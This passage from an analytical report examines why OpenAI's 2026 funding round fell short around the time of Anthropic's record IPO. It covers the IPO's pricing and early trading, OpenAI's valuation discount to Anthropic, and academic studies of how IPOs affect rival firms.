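The order of events doesn't completely rule out the S-1 as a cause of the first cut, because people act on what they expect. Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish the round before investors could study Anthropic's disclosures. If OpenAI lowered its price to attract buyers quickly, the prospect of the S-1 affected the round before anyone had read it.

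OpenAI's order book would settle most of the disagreement between the three views. It presumably shows how much each investor wanted in September, on October 22 and on each day of the final week. The published S-1 could not have caused any reductions made before October 26. The filing would be the most likely cause if most reductions came from Monday to Wednesday, and the market would be if most came on Thursday and Friday. Two investors could still have cut their orders on the same day for different reasons, which only their internal notes would show.

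The public will probably see only part of that record. A company that files an S-1 has to list the unregistered shares it sold over the previous three years. OpenAI's filing should therefore give the dates and amounts of its autumn sales, but it won't have to list the investors who lost interest.

### The pricing and trading of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic priced its IPO on November 18 at $83 a share, above its range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company also increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. The original number would have raised $64.4 billion at the top of the range. *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share* (Manasvi, 2026) reports that the final sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an IPO.

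Some reports give a total of $107.3 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, says this includes a $26 billion private placement, a separate sale at the same $83 to chosen buyers, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The remaining $81.3 billion is a better measure of ordinary investors' appetite, because those three companies sell computing capacity or chips and could get some of their money back as revenue. Still, the private placement was more than twice as large as OpenAI's first close.

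The IPO price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, 55% more than in May. That is a fully diluted valuation, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites Axios. It counts existing shares and those that employees and others have a right to receive later. Valuations in private rounds usually count shares the same way, so the figure can be compared with OpenAI's.

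Even so, the $1.5 trillion valuation disappointed people who remembered the September target. Park (2026), in *Anthropic’s September 1 Triple Release Is a $2 Trillion IPO Playbook*, cited reports by Bloomberg and *Fortune* that Anthropic was aiming for $2 trillion. The price range of $70 to $78 implied only about $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion, so Anthropic had greatly lowered its target before exceeding it. The final price was 6% above the top of the range, but the valuation was 25% below the September target.

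Others doubted that the shares were cheap at that price. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". The research firm New Constructs had said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

Trading began on November 19 at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares fell to about $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that worries about AI pushed major US indexes to seven-month lows.

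Anthropic's 17% rise on the first day is notable mainly because the rest of the market fell. Banks usually price an IPO somewhat below what they expect the market to pay, so that their clients make a profit, and SpaceX's shares had risen 19% on their first day in June. By the end of trading, investors who had bought Anthropic's shares at $83 had a paper gain of $13.9 billion, more than OpenAI had received in the first close of its funding round.

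Those buyers could have lost the gain within days. The shares fell as low as $73.85 the following week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and then rose 15.9% on November 30. They traded at $112.71 on the morning of December 2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a high of $123.18 and a closing price of $119.68 for December 3. But the article appeared at about 1 p.m. in New York, three hours before the market closed, so the $119.68 must be a midday price.

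### Whether investors avoided AI or OpenAI

The main indexes hit seven-month lows on November 19, so they were below their October 30 level and Anthropic faced a worse market than OpenAI had. Anthropic still found more buyers than it had planned for. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the third view, that investors had no money left for any AI company.

A general loss of enthusiasm lowered the price of both companies. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation 25% below its September target, while OpenAI cut its valuation by 11%. Landymore describes a broad downturn in AI stocks and quotes an investor who told the *Financial Times* that the "air has come out of the bubble". He also mentions fear of a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats won the midterm elections. That fear may have hurt OpenAI in November and December, but the elections took place after the October deadline.

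The two companies differed much more in how much they sold. After lowering its price, OpenAI raised a little over a third of the $30 billion it had first sought. Anthropic lowered its price more and then sold 155 million more shares than planned. OpenAI may not have lowered its price enough. Or some investors may have been unwilling to buy at any price OpenAI was likely to accept, because they didn't trust its figures or expected it to run short of cash. Nobody can tell from the outcome which explanation is right, because OpenAI never offered the shares at a valuation of, say, $1 trillion.

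Excluding the new money, Anthropic's IPO valuation was about $1.39 trillion to $1.42 trillion, depending on whether the $1.5 trillion includes the private placement. If Anthropic issued few other shares after May, its share price had risen about 44% to 47% since then. OpenAI's had risen about 47% since March. Buyers accepted almost the same increase for both companies, but Anthropic attracted more than seven times as much money at its price, even without the private placement.

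According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the news site Semafor in the week of the IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's sale supports his claim. But OpenAI was still about $9 billion short of its reduced target, so if he was right about demand in general, something about OpenAI's shares or their terms was deterring buyers.

That something could be the difficulty of selling them. The IPO shows that money was available for a listed AI company with Anthropic's accounts, but not whether the listing or the accounts mattered more.

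A list of the investors who reduced their commitments to OpenAI, and what each of them bought in November, would help considerably in testing the three views. Part of this information should become public in 2027. Large US fund managers report their listed shares every quarter, so by mid-February anyone will be able to see which of them held Anthropic at the end of December. Many mutual funds also publish their private holdings. If a fund that talked to OpenAI in October turns out to own $2 billion of Anthropic and no new OpenAI shares, it clearly had money for AI. If it bought neither, caution about the whole industry becomes a more likely explanation.

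### OpenAI's discount to Anthropic

Investors who judged OpenAI by comparison with Anthropic would have cared about the difference between the two valuations. In September, OpenAI hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and Anthropic hoped for $2 trillion, which would have put OpenAI at a 30% discount to Anthropic.

The later figures in the table assume that Anthropic's valuation moved in line with its share price from $1.5 trillion at $83.

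| | Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's valuation | OpenAI's valuation | OpenAI's discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes in September | – | $2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 30% |
| IPO price, November 18 | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 17% |
| First-day close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 29% |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 6% |
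| Close, November 30 | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 35% |
| During trading, December 3 | $119.68 | $2.16 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 42% |

If OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money, as seems most likely, and the company raises the full $20 billion, the discount is 15% at the IPO price and 28% at the first-day close.

OpenAI became more expensive relative to Anthropic between September and the IPO, which supports the second view. OpenAI's 17% discount was also small for a company with 41% less revenue in the third quarter, much larger operating losses and shares that are hard to sell.

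But investors deciding on October 30 did not know any of the prices after September. They expected Anthropic to be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, which put OpenAI's discount between 17% and 38%. At a 17% discount OpenAI looked expensive for its revenue, and at 38% it looked roughly fair. Investors could find out which by waiting three weeks, so even those with no view on which company was better had a reason to delay. The uncertainty came more from the approaching IPO than from the accounts in the S-1.

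The recovery in Anthropic's shares also tests whether relative price was the main obstacle. On December 3, OpenAI's 42% discount nearly matched the difference in revenue, so the two companies cost about the same per dollar of third-quarter sales. If price was the main obstacle, OpenAI should find it easier to raise the rest of its $20 billion while Anthropic's shares stay this high. If investors still refuse, they are more likely objecting to OpenAI's losses or its lack of published accounts.

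The *Financial Times* reported on December 1 that about $11 billion had been secured, but the report came too early to decide this. By then, Anthropic's shares had closed above $100 only once, and OpenAI's discount had been close to zero a week earlier.

### How IPOs affect competitors

Economists have studied whether IPOs harm other companies in the same industry. Hsu, Reed and Rocholl (2010), in *The New Game in Town*, looked at the share prices of listed companies when a competitor went public, using a sample of 134 large American IPOs and broad industry categories. Within days of an IPO, the rest of the industry lost between 0.5% and 1.0% of its market value, according to Spiegel and Tookes (2016), in *Identifying An IPO’s Impact on Rival Firms*. The average longer-run loss was just under 2%.

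Hsu and his colleagues also examined withdrawn IPOs. Competitors' shares tended to rise when a company withdrew, which suggests that investors saw a completed IPO as a threat. Competitors' operating results got worse after completed IPOs. The researchers thought the newly listed companies had gained an advantage, partly from having more money to spend and partly from the approval of the banks that sold their shares. Anthropic could likewise use its $107.3 billion to buy computing capacity or cut prices, for example.

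The usual effect, a loss of 1%, would take $12.5 billion off a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is far too little to explain the $150 billion OpenAI had cut from its asking price before Anthropic published its S-1. But Spiegel and Tookes cite figures showing that the median company going public in the United States between 1980 and 2015 had a market value of $178 million. Anthropic is thousands of times as large, and bigger than its main competitor, so its offering could have a larger effect than usual.

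A fall in competitors' share prices after an IPO doesn't prove that the IPO caused it. Suppose a supermarket is about to open on a street with two bakeries. One bakery's owner expects this and sells shares while profits are still high. A year later, both bakeries earn less because of the supermarket, not because of the share sale.

Spiegel and Tookes designed a test to separate the two possibilities. They built a mathematical model of companies competing for customers and estimated it for each industry from the competitors' data, leaving out the company that had gone public. The model assumes that profitability changes by the same proportion at every company in the industry. If one company's profitability falls from 10 to 8, another's should fall from 5 to 4. They then used it to forecast the results of all the companies, including the new one, and calculated how far each forecast was wrong:

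forecast error = actual result − forecast

forecast error = α + τ × IPO + other factors + random error

Here IPO is 1 for the newly listed company and 0 for its competitors, and α is a constant. The test depends on τ, the amount by which the newly listed company outperforms the industry trend. τ should be positive if going public strengthens a company at its competitors' expense, and about zero if all the companies are following the same trend.

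Spiegel and Tookes found no significant effect on companies' value or profitability, using three and five years of data. To check that the test could detect an advantage for the new companies, they artificially raised those companies' results by 1%, 2% or 3% and ran it again. The test detected the added advantage in 22 of 24 cases. They concluded that a company going public is more a warning sign of trouble than a cause of it.

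Spiegel and Tookes found that products tended to become more alike. After an IPO, customers became three to four times easier to lure away, and competitors' profitability in the median industry eventually fell by 10% to 20%. Industries varied widely, however, and profitability rose in some. *An IPO's Impact on Rival Firms* (Spiegel and Tookes, 2014), an early summary of the research, described an IPO as the sign of a period with lower profits and customers who switch more readily.

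Spiegel and Tookes (2020) are less categorical in the final version of their paper, *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?* They still attribute most of the changes in competitors' performance to industry trends that also lead companies to go public, but they identify some "competitive" IPOs, in which the newly public company gains and its competitors lose.

The AI industry in 2026 showed signs of the trend that Spiegel and Tookes describe. Developers were cutting prices, and some customers had moved from Claude to OpenAI because it was cheaper. This trend would make investors doubt OpenAI whether or not Anthropic went public, which favours the first view. It would also be a problem for Anthropic, so it can't by itself explain why investors preferred one company to the other.

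One of Spiegel and Tookes's supporting arguments clearly doesn't apply here. They reasoned that if IPOs seriously harmed rivals, the largest company in an industry would buy the newcomer before it could list. In the median industry in their sample, the largest company was more than 20 times the size of the one going public, so it could overpay heavily and still benefit. OpenAI was smaller than Anthropic and had trouble raising $20 billion.

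### Weak companies and similar shares

Henry (2023), in *The competitive effects of IPOs on industry rivals*, found that after three years an IPO had no effect on the average competitor's sales growth, profit margin or value relative to its assets, though an average can hide harm to particular competitors. He compared industries in which a planned IPO went ahead with those in which it did not. Companies are more likely to complete an IPO if the market rises after they file, so he used the Nasdaq's returns after the filing to isolate the IPO's effect. This works if those returns affect competitors' later results only through the IPO.

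In Henry's study, competitors with little cash or a lot of debt did worse on all three measures, and they also invested less and hired more slowly. OpenAI was still receiving money from its March round in October, so it wasn't short of cash. But it expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in by 2030, so it depended on outside money much as those competitors did.

Research on China comes closer to the view that investors were choosing where to put limited money. Chinese regulators have sometimes suspended all IPOs, which lets researchers see how listed companies' shares react when the supply of new shares stops. Packer and Spiegel (2020) studied the three most recent suspensions and concluded that IPOs hurt listed companies both through direct competition and because a new share may be a close substitute for an existing one in investors' portfolios. For example, a fund that wants to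 own a frontier AI developer needs OpenAI less once it can buy Anthropic, even if the two never compete for customers. Packer and Spiegel also found that weaker companies suffered more.

In another study of China, whose results appear in *Industry Spillover Effects of IPOs in The Saudi Stock Market*, Li and Zhang (2021) found instead that competitors' shares rose when a company in their industry went public. They attribute this to investors who couldn't get enough of the new shares and bought similar ones. Some investors who received fewer Anthropic shares than they wanted may have done the same, but they could buy Alphabet or Nvidia shares in seconds, while they would have had to negotiate to invest in OpenAI. By early December, there was no sign that this demand had reached OpenAI's round.

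### From listed competitors to a private one

All these results come from listed companies. If investors become slightly less keen on a listed company, its share price might fall by 1%, which may not affect the business. OpenAI had fixed its price, so a similar loss of interest would have reduced the amount it raised. The studies measured share prices and business results, but didn't estimate how much less money a private company raises when a competitor lists. If many investors were close to undecided, a loss of interest that would only slightly lower a share price could in principle greatly reduce the amount raised.

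The dates don't match well either. Hsu and his colleagues found the losses around completed IPOs, and Henry and Spiegel and Tookes followed companies for years afterwards. OpenAI lowered its target 19 days before Anthropic priced its shares. Investors confident that the IPO would go ahead could have reacted early, but they had expected it since June, so much of any reaction should have come before the autumn.

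Listed AI companies can't serve as proxies for OpenAI in testing this one case. Amazon and Alphabet own part of Anthropic and compete with it, so a successful IPO could raise the value of their shares while strengthening a competitor.

The most useful missing record is a series of prices for OpenAI's existing shares, which employees and early investors sometimes sell privately. If buyers offered clearly less on October 27 than on October 23, the S-1 would be a likely reason, because Alphabet's fall came later, on October 29. A drop that began on October 29 would suggest that the market was the cause. Such sales are infrequent and their terms vary, so even a complete list might contain too few from that week to show a difference.
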